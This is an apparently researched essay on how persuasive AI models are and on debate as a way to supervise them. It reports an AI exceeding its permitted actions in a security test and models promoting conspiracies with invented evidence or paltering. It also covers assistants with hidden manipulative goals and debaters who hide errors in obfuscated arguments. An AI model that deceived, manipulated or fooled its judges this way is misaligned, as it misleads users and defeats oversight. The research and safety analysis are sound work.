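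The researchers then compared 13 conditions, each a type of human persuader or a version of the AI. The average number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). On this scale, going from 4 claims to 12 corresponds to about the same change in persuasive effect as going from 12 to 37. When the researchers counted only accurate claims, R² fell to 0.75.

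The correlation over 13 averages shows that the more persuasive groups tended to make more claims, but not that adding a claim to a given conversation would make it more persuasive. The groups that made more claims also tended to write longer messages and differed in other ways. The 89% doesn't apply to individuals either, because averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of the variation in why one person changes their mind and another doesn't. The drop from 0.89 to 0.75 is also uncertain, since with 13 points the rough 95% intervals for the two figures (0.67 to 0.97 and 0.36 to 0.92) overlap widely.

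The constrained AI provides better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers imposed the constraint themselves. But they changed length, speed and number of claims at once, and one result is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, implying a rise from roughly three to four and a half. The constrained AI made about 12, in conversations that also ran longer. If only the number of claims mattered, it should have beaten the coached debaters by perhaps two or three points, but it only tied, so something else in the debaters' messages apparently made up the difference.

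Across individual conversations, participants' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were inaccurate ($r = 0.05$). This is the most important finding for judge accuracy. People who heard more claims felt they had learned more, and this held equally for inaccurate and accurate claims. Project Debater did best when its organizers asked audiences which side had enriched their knowledge, and this evidence suggests that false claims could score as well as true ones on that question.

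### Ten months later, and with money

In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments re-rated their positions. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Any lasting effect from a 14-minute chat is surprising, and this one makes it less likely that participants had merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. However, the researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up.

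Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI could get people to give money, since people can change a questionnaire rating without giving anything up. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Giving away part of a small bonus is also a much easier decision than signing up for a monthly payment.

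### Whether truth has an advantage

According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, better models pose less risk of deception if true claims have a strong advantage over false ones and that advantage grows as arguments become more persuasive. If truth has no advantage, a capable model could find persuasive arguments for any position.

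Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked to a model instructed to argue for or against it. Because participants started near the middle of the scale, both sides had about equal room to move them. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

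The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed by further training. Its arguments for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and its arguments against lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With ordinary GPT-4o the figures were 11.9 and 12.9, so the standard safeguards made little difference. If a coin toss decided which side such a model argued, the people it talked to would, on average, end up no closer to the truth.

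Arguments for the truth more often produced large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for those against) and as containing more new information. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more after the misleading conversations. In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Stafford expects people to trust models less if made-up facts contaminate them. That may happen over time, but only if people discover that the facts were made up.

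In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when told to argue against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when told to argue in favour. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote the theory, it didn't do so, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing the opposite. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, which accounts for part of the weaker effect in favour.

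When it did argue for the theory, though, it was still 64% as effective as it had been without the instruction. It chose suggestive facts and left out their context, as the debater with the roofing invoice did at the town meeting. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and a fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find little to correct.

A fourth experiment used newer models from four companies and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised or lowered people's belief in a theory by 16 to 25 points, depending on which side they argued. When they promoted a theory, 41% of Claude's claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief the most. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points even among people it was supposed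 to convince. Much of truth's advantage in these experiments therefore came from how the models behaved, and little from listeners' ability to spot falsehoods.

Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After they heard the case against their theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Among participants who talked to the three models that promoted the theories, the share who would post in favour rose by at most 9 points.

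Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory were then told that the model had misled them and had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This is the closest any of these experiments came to adding an opponent, but the correction came immediately, with the researchers' authority behind it, and the first model couldn't reply. In a real debate, that model could reply, and might use rhetorical manipulation.

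### From the laboratory to the election

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect on politics so far, which would be surprising if AI persuades better than champion debaters. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, and they lost badly, doing worse in key races than the polls had predicted. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of those it targeted responded. Foreign influence operations have been similarly ineffective. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

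The election results are weak evidence because many things decide an election and advertisements differ from conversations. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain, in which conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more effective than single static messages.

The response rate is more informative. If the chatbots had moved everyone who responded by 12.9 points, as the AI did in the laboratory, the average shift across all the voters the campaign targeted would have been about 0.2 points. A chatbot with a large effect in the laboratory could therefore have almost none on an election, because researchers pay participants to spend a quarter of an hour on a conversation, while most voters ignore a text from a campaign.

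Simon also thinks it is difficult to get people's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, language models cost a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful but much smaller than one might expect, given that the models write messages almost for free.

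One reply to this sceptical case is that volume can compensate for a low response rate. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of campaigns whose chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day.

Chatbots also often don't need to compete for attention, because people come to them. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information and that chatbots were recommending candidates. These users resemble the laboratory participants more than they resemble the voters who ignored a text. Unlike these chatbots, the laboratory models had instructions to change people's minds. A company that gave its chatbot such instructions would already have users to persuade.

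Laboratory tests may also underestimate how persuasive models can be. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests of GPT-4o based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. In OpenAI's internal test, contractors rated the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts on the forum itself, and these reached the 98th percentile of users. Their personas included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which no laboratory study could ethically allow. But people who post on that forum have already offered their attention, so the experiment doesn't resolve the objection about attention.

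Linch, who writes for the research organization Forethought, still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects. Linch estimates that current AI is somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include capturing attention and building relationships. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) adds that AI could soon exceed the best humans, in which case today's lack of effects would be a poor guide to future effects.

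AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists cases of AI influence outside the laboratory. State-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies. In one of AISI's own security tests, a model went beyond its permitted actions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI acknowledges that these cases don't show how effective the influence is. But a success rate too low to matter in an election could be enough here, because the persuader needs to convince only one well-placed person.

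### A third model that warns the user

If listeners can't detect inaccurate claims themselves, another model might do it for them. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second model that reads a conversation as it happens and privately warns the user of possible manipulation. The warden can't block or rewrite anything, and the user can ignore its warnings.

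The experiment had 120 participants, each of whom made four decisions with an AI's help: which candidate to hire, which files a coding assistant could access, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as steering the user towards a fund with a high broker fee. Users made the choice that served the hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Both figures include users who would have made that choice anyway. The warden reduced the rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios, but by only 19 points in the hiring decision, where the reduction wasn't statistically significant.

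The warden also raised false alarms about honest assistants. In the hiring decision, it sometimes flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. In the investment decision, it flagged advice to maximize expected returns as suspicious. Users with honest assistants made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present.

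That harm is small next to the 35-point benefit, but honest assistants may be far more common than manipulative ones. If one conversation in ten were manipulative, a warden would prevent 3.5 bad decisions per hundred conversations and cause almost 8. The two effects balance when about 20% of conversations are manipulative. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but in the file-access scenario, for example, a false alarm usually led users to share specific files instead of a whole folder, which did little harm. A warden therefore makes most sense where manipulation is common or where a single successful manipulation would do serious harm.

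Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations, with another model in place of the user, to find out how capable a warden has to be. Manipulative assistants succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. Even the weaker warden therefore provided most of the protection. The simulations are only a rough guide to human behavior, since the researchers found that no single model predicted human decisions well. But in the experiment with real users, a warden weaker than the manipulator also cut the manipulator's success by more than half.

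## The 2018 proposal to supervise AI through debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training two models by having them argue before a human judge and rewarding the winner. They wanted to keep both models from learning to mislead people. A warden, by contrast, protects users from an assistant that developers have already trained.

### Answers that nobody can check

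Training by human feedback works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad. For some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, people can show a model what to do. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, most people can't demonstrate the task but can see whether the robot has succeeded. If a program plays Go better than any human, though, people can't tell whether there is a better move than the one it recommends, so they can't reward it correctly.

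A second copy of the program can help by looking for the best reply to the move. The first copy answers that reply, and they continue until the game ends and even a beginner can count the score. One game doesn't prove how the others would go, but if both players are strong, the result is good evidence about the opening move.

In Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving explained how Go led him to debate. He had been considering having one model explain another's answers. People might not understand the explanations, so he would need another model to explain those, with no obvious end. Then AlphaGo, a Go program that improved by playing against itself, became extremely strong. Irving realized that if one model looked for flaws in an answer and another looked for flaws in the criticism, they would be playing a game, and machine learning was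 good at games.

Debate was also a variant of Christiano's earlier proposal, amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for a model to answer. Amplification depends on the person asking the right questions. An employer who doesn't suspect that a candidate's name is influencing her won't ask about it, but in a debate, the opposing debater can point it out.

### The rules, and a dispute about prime numbers

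Both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides who won. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to choose whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so they can't both gain by fooling the judge together. The debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same, so neither has to lie. After training, a user can take a debater's first answer without holding the debate.

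One of the paper's examples concerns counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob disputes her total, so she has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Bob challenges one half, Alice divides that half in the same way, and the debate keeps narrowing.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Bob challenges |
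|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge checks that Alice's halves add up each time and that 9 is $3\times3$, and Bob wins. Bob always had a wrong half to challenge, because if a total is wrong and the halves add up to it, at least one half must be wrong too. If Alice had said six, she could have given a true count at every stage, and Bob would have had no winning challenge. For a range of about a billion numbers, 30 challenges would be enough, but Bob would need a lot of computing to know which half is wrong.

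Ordinary questions are harder to divide this neatly. In another of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it's warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which the judge can look up. Alice would lose if she switched to Hawaii at this point, because Bali only had to be a better answer than Alaska. The debate can leave out beaches and prices because each debater is supposed to choose its strongest line of argument, which lets the judge infer how the other lines would have gone. The judge won't hear a better objection to Bali if Alice overlooks it.

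### Why lying should lose

The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. That claim depends on several premises. The debaters must be about equally capable, which developers can arrange by using two copies of one model. A false answer must depend on some false step that the opponent can find. The opponent must be able to make the liar defend smaller and smaller parts of that step, and the judge must recognize the truth when the part is small enough. If all this holds, the opponent can win by refuting any one part of the liar's story, so the liar has to defend every part. A model rewarded only for winning would then learn to tell the truth without being given the right answers.

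Irving illustrated this in the podcast with a debate about whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A liar who gives a false definition of NP loses when the opponent points to Wikipedia. If the liar says vaguely that some algorithm probably exists, the opponent asks for it. The liar then has to invent one, and the opponent can look for an error simple enough for the judge to check by algebra. Irving called the premises "large assumptions", and the 2018 paper treats the claim as something to test in each setting.

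The researchers tried debate informally with people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a judge who couldn't see it. They could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully points out the cat's green eye and Bob says it's a blade of grass. She replies that grass would continue above or below the spot. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so when he doesn't, the judge can assume she is right about the colour.

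The honest side usually won, but *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives a reason to distrust that result. If a judge asks both sides to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, a human liar will struggle to invent them fast enough, but a language model may not. The paper also describes an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which a layperson who had been present throughout believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. An honest debater therefore needs to know what the judge is thinking as well as where the lie is. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions.

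In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model with its safeguards removed argued people into false theories about as well as out of them. This doesn't refute the claim, because the experiments tested whether lies persuade people when no opponent replies, not whether an equally capable debater can expose them.

### One judge, one advocate, two opponents

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need, to see how much an opponent might add in principle. They replaced the human judge with a fast computer program. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length $n$, such as $n^3$. For $n=100$, $n^3$ is a million steps, while exponential growth such as $2^n$ gives about $10^{30}$.

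The problems that such a judge can decide alone form the class P. Now suppose the question is whether 100 parcels will fit into three vans without overloading any of them. The judge may have no fast way to find out, but if an advocate shows it a packing that works, it only has to add up the weights. Problems whose yes answers can be checked in this way form the class NP. If $H$ is the judge's program, $q$ the question and $x$ the advocate's evidence, the answer is yes when $\exists x\,H(q,x)$, meaning that some $x$ makes the judge accept.

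One advocate is less help if the question is whether a packing is the cheapest possible, because showing that packing doesn't rule out a cheaper one. An opponent can settle the matter by producing the cheaper packing, if there is one. The formula becomes $\exists x\,\forall y\,H(q,x,y)$: there is some $x$ that makes the judge accept whatever $y$ the opponent offers. Each "there is" ($\exists$) is a move for Alice, who wants a yes, and each "for every" ($\forall$) is a move for Bob, who wants a no. A longer formula makes a longer game, as in this small example where each letter stands for 0 or 1:

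$$\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z:\ (x=1 \text{ or } y=1)\ \text{ and }\ y\neq z$$

Alice picks $x$, Bob picks $y$, Alice picks $z$, and the judge checks whether both conditions hold. The possible games form a tree with eight endings. If Alice opens with 1, she can always win by making $z$ the opposite of Bob's $y$. If she opens with 0, Bob can make the first condition fail by also picking 0. Since Alice can force a win, the statement is true. The judge reads only three moves and evaluates one ending. With 100 letters there would be $2^{100}$ endings, but the judge would read only 100 moves.

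| Help for the judge | Condition for a yes | Class | Comparable way of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $H(q)$ | P | Imitating people's answers |
| One advocate | $\exists x\,H(q,x)$ | NP | Rewarding answers that people can judge |
| Two opponents, polynomially many moves | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE | Debate |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem that debate can decide in this model, because a computer can search the whole tree one branch at a time and reuse the same memory. Debate can also decide everything in PSPACE, for much the same reason that Bob could catch Alice over the primes. A program with $s$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^s$ states, so if it finishes, it takes at most about $2^s$ steps. Alice states what the memory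 contains halfway through the run, and Bob says which half is wrong. They repeat this on that half, and after about $s$ rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

Complexity theorists expect each class in the table to be larger than the one above it, but they haven't proved even that NP is larger than P. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, theorists had considered this analogue a warm-up for the P versus NP question since the late 1970s. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematical idea behind the debate analogy, that unlimited debaters can convince a limited judge, back to a 1981 publication.

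The judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one operation in it. The judge reads only the location of that operation and the three values involved, which is about 23 bits for a computation of a million operations.

The analogy assumes that the judge is as reliable as the program $H$, which makes no mistakes, has no biases and always gives the same verdict on the same input. The theorem also lets the researchers choose a different $H$ for each problem, so it guarantees that a suitable judge exists but not that a particular person would be suitable.

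The theorem assumes even more about the debaters, who play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps to locate the lie. It therefore sets a stricter test, in which an honest debater with limited computing power has to beat a liar with unlimited power. An honest debater with limited power may also face an obfuscated argument, whose error it can't find. In 2018, Irving and colleagues presented the theorem only as an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They took from it the hope that the models' abilities, rather than the judge's, would limit what people could supervise.

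### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 were too weak to test the proposal in words, so Irving and colleagues tested it with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that they had trained to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen ink pixels (four in another version). Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, which it announced at the start. They took turns revealing an ink pixel, and the judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

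| Pixels revealed | Judge accuracy, random pixels | Judge accuracy, debate with the lie announced | Judge accuracy, debate with the lie left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The researchers favored the liar by trying all nine false digits on every image and counting a win for the liar if any of them fooled the judge. But announcing the lie made the honest debater's job easier, because it could choose pixels that ruled out one particular digit. In the last column, the judge chose among all ten digits, as it did with random pixels, and any mistake counted as a win for the liar. Those results are more comparable to the random-pixel results, and they show gains of 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. Irving and colleagues preferred the announced version because debaters in their proposal state their answers first. Neither version shows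 how much the opponent contributed, since the researchers didn't compare debate with consultancy, where a single debater would have chosen all the pixels.

A search program chose each pixel for the debaters after trying 10,000 possible continuations on the judge, so the debaters did not learn to debate. The experiment shows that honesty usually wins when both sides play very well, but it does not show that training would produce such players.

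OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *AI safety via debate* (2018), suggests that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that support a lie. If the digit is a 5 and the liar says 6, he can reveal real ink from the curve at the bottom, which would also fit a 6. The honest debater can then reveal ink at the top right, where most 6s have none. Most successful lies claimed an 8 or a 9. A 5 can pass for an 8 because the best evidence against an 8 is a gap in the ink, and the rules didn't let either debater reveal a gap.

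The experiment therefore tests how well competing debaters select evidence. It provides little evidence about debates in language, since a pixel can't be false or ambiguous and the judge never had to follow an argument or decide whether to believe a statement. The debaters' advantage was also in seeing more rather than reasoning better. Irving raised this distinction again in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, where he asked in what way the debaters know more than the judge, because the answer will differ between tasks.

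### The authors' own doubts

Much of the 2018 paper is about how debate could fail, starting with the judge. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a debater might win by telling judges what they want to hear. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing better judges, training them, or taking a majority vote. But voting can make judgments less accurate. If three judges each have a 40% chance of being right about a two-answer question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right only 35% of the time. Irving and Askell expected debate to have a similar effect, making good judges better and bad ones worse. They didn't know whether most people are good enough judges for debate to help.

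A judge may also not understand the subject. The paper describes a hypothetical dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never heard of either can still see whether the conclusion follows from statements that both debaters accept. Alice can't keep shifting her objection to other lines, because she has to name the first mistake in the proof. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and said that only experiments could show whether people can judge such debates reliably.

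Other questions, such as whether to subsidize preschool, depend on many considerations rather than a single decisive step, but a debate follows only one line of argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that one debater summarize all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the considerations add up, as in the primes example, but they weren't sure that it works more generally. They also had no general solution for processes that involve chance. For example, a liar could describe a coin landing heads a hundred times in a row, and the opponent couldn't call any single toss impossible. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later designed protocols that allow for chance.

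Training might also fail to find honest play, even if honesty is the best strategy. Two debaters could both become honest, lose the ability to catch lies because they never meet any, and then be helpless when one starts lying again. Developers can sometimes prevent this by training a model against its own earlier versions, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that training would converge. Debaters might also give worse answers than models trained without debate, because arguing takes up some of their capacity. Irving and colleagues replied that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, and that people may not want answers that nobody can explain to them. With the second point, they concede that safety may reduce performance, which matters if competitors won't accept the same loss.

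Rewarding models for convincing people may train them to deceive, and the success of language models against champion debaters makes that worry more serious. Irving and colleagues thought rewarding both debaters for honesty would be worse, because somebody would have to recognize honesty, and two debaters with a shared reward could agree on the same lie. Models trained in other ways can also learn to fool whoever rewards them, but in debate an opponent at least gains by exposing the deception. Short statements should also help, since a debater that needs several turns to manipulate the judge gives its opponent time to warn her.

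People wouldn't have time to judge every training debate, so the 2018 paper suggests training a model to predict their verdicts. In the 2019 podcast, Irving said that if judging took human-level reasoning, developers would first have to make sure this model was trustworthy, which was the problem debate was supposed to solve. He hoped that checking one statement against the next would be much easier than constructing the argument, but considered the matter unresolved.

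## Arguments too long to check, and protocols designed for them

The 2018 proposal works only if the honest debater can find the false step in a liar's argument and make the liar defend it. *Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested this with human debaters at OpenAI in the second half of 2019.

### Debates about icebergs and pipes

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time within 10 minutes. They set this target, instead of a small gain over a baseline, because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage.

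Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. When one honest debater asked about an iceberg with uneven density, the opponent asked what that meant and added a new question. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating their most compelling points.

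The researchers therefore divided debates into rounds. Each debater made a short argument of two to four claims, both raised objections, and the next round dealt with only one disputed objection. Whoever won the last round won the debate. This made it harder to change the subject. But debaters had only 250 characters for each argument, and dishonest ones took advantage of ambiguous words.

One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the tub needn't overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

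The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no record of which part of its argument later came under attack. If it consistently says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater knows which step to challenge. If its answers vary, she can show the judge the contradiction. With a language model, developers only have to delete the later messages before asking the question. People can't be copied, so the human debaters went back to the earlier round and replayed the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent.

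Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list other problems and the rules they added:

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | Debaters may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the score |
| People disagree about what counts as "true" | Debaters argue about which of two answers is better |
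| A debater exaggerates how certain a claim is | The score depends on the stated probabilities |

The last rule is necessary to discourage exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the true outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, he gains only $\ln(0.9999/0.98)\approx0.02$ on his opponent when the claim is true and loses $\ln(0.02/0.0001)\approx5.3$ when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

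The researchers also had to change how they chose judges, because workers from an online platform were often inattentive. New judges had to answer all five questions in a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who read carefully but weren't experts.

One problem remained, and it came up when Barnes played both sides in a debate about whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. She was confident it would if there were no friction, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to imply that water would squirt farther from one pipe. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

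### A hundred steps and one error

Barnes had run into an obfuscated argument, a long argument that contains an error which neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a preschool spent exactly £50,000 last year and supports this with a ledger of 100 entries that add up to that sum. The honest debater knows the total is wrong because she has seen the bank balance. Exactly one entry is false, but neither debater knows which. The judge has time to compare only one entry with its receipt.

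The honest debater can truthfully say only that each entry has a 1% chance of being false. If she accuses entry 37, there is a 99% chance that the judge will find nothing wrong with it. The judge would need to check 50 entries to have an even chance of finding the error. Dividing the ledger into ten groups of ten doesn't help, because the honest debater has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right group and then a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right entry within it.

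The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because an honest bookkeeper with 100 correct entries might face a dishonest opponent who says, "One of these is false, but I don't know which." To the judge, this debate looks almost the same as one in which an entry really is false. If she considers the two equally likely and finds that one random entry is correct, the probability that all 100 entries are correct rises only from 50% to about 50.3% ($1/1.99$).

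She would also need to be extremely sure of each step. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single claim to favour the honest side, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, an argument with 100 steps has only a 37% chance of being free of errors ($0.99^{100}$).

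In the ledger example, the honest debater could show the judge the bank balance. But sometimes an honest debater knows an argument is wrong for a reason the judge can't assess, such as an intuition from having solved many physics problems.

A liar can produce such arguments without knowing where the error is. To defend a false claim $F$, he chooses another claim $A$ that has about a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". The second statement is false if $A$ is true, and the first is false otherwise. He can split each statement again in a similar way, and after seven rounds he has 128 statements, exactly one of which is false. This undermines the hope that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, because the liar needs only a few steps to build an argument in which the honest debater may be unable to find the error.

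Barnes and Christiano found they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They saw no reliable way to tell them from honest arguments, though they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The examples show that skilled people can use the strategy on real questions, but not how often it would beat an equally skilled opponent.

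They concluded that a judge can trust an argument when it is either short enough for the debaters to search completely or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many errors.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, is for arguments that the debaters can search completely. In its simplest version, Alice does the whole task and writes down every step in a form that a careful person could check. Bob reads everything and names one step that he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step. In the ledger example, Bob would have to go through all 100 receipts, but he would then know which entry to challenge.

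The name refers to limits on the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For a task of $T$ steps, the honest debater can, by the theorem, win with about $T\log T$ steps of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. The debaters predict how a person would judge each step, and only the judge consults real people. A developer training a model to draft contracts could therefore show human raters the same small number of sentences from a contract of any length.

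People don't always agree, so a second theorem allows for judgements that vary. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study, claiming that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. Bob can stop the debate there. Human raters then look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close to 75%. The theorem guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result increases that figure.

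This guarantee requires more human judgements when small changes in people's answers have a large effect on the conclusion. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which the argument can magnify such a change. If a shift of one percentage point in people's answers moves the probability of the final result by at most one point, $K=1$. In an argument with 100 steps that must all hold, $K$ is about 100. The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$, so this argument would need about 10,000 times as many as one with $K=1$.

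A constant number of judgements can still be large. Even with $K=1$, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million human answers about the disputed step ($192\times150^2\times\ln100$). Proofs of this kind seldom try to keep such numbers small, and the researchers' computer-checked version uses different constants. The theorem shows how the required work grows, but it gives little indication of how much work an actual debate would take.

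Later work measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must inspect, in the question and the transcript, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly. If $f$ is the question and a circuit of $s$ simple logical operations can compute the answer, then

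$$\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le\log_2 s+3.$$

These bits give the location of the operation that Bob disputes and its three values, so the judge needs only one more bit when the computation doubles in size.

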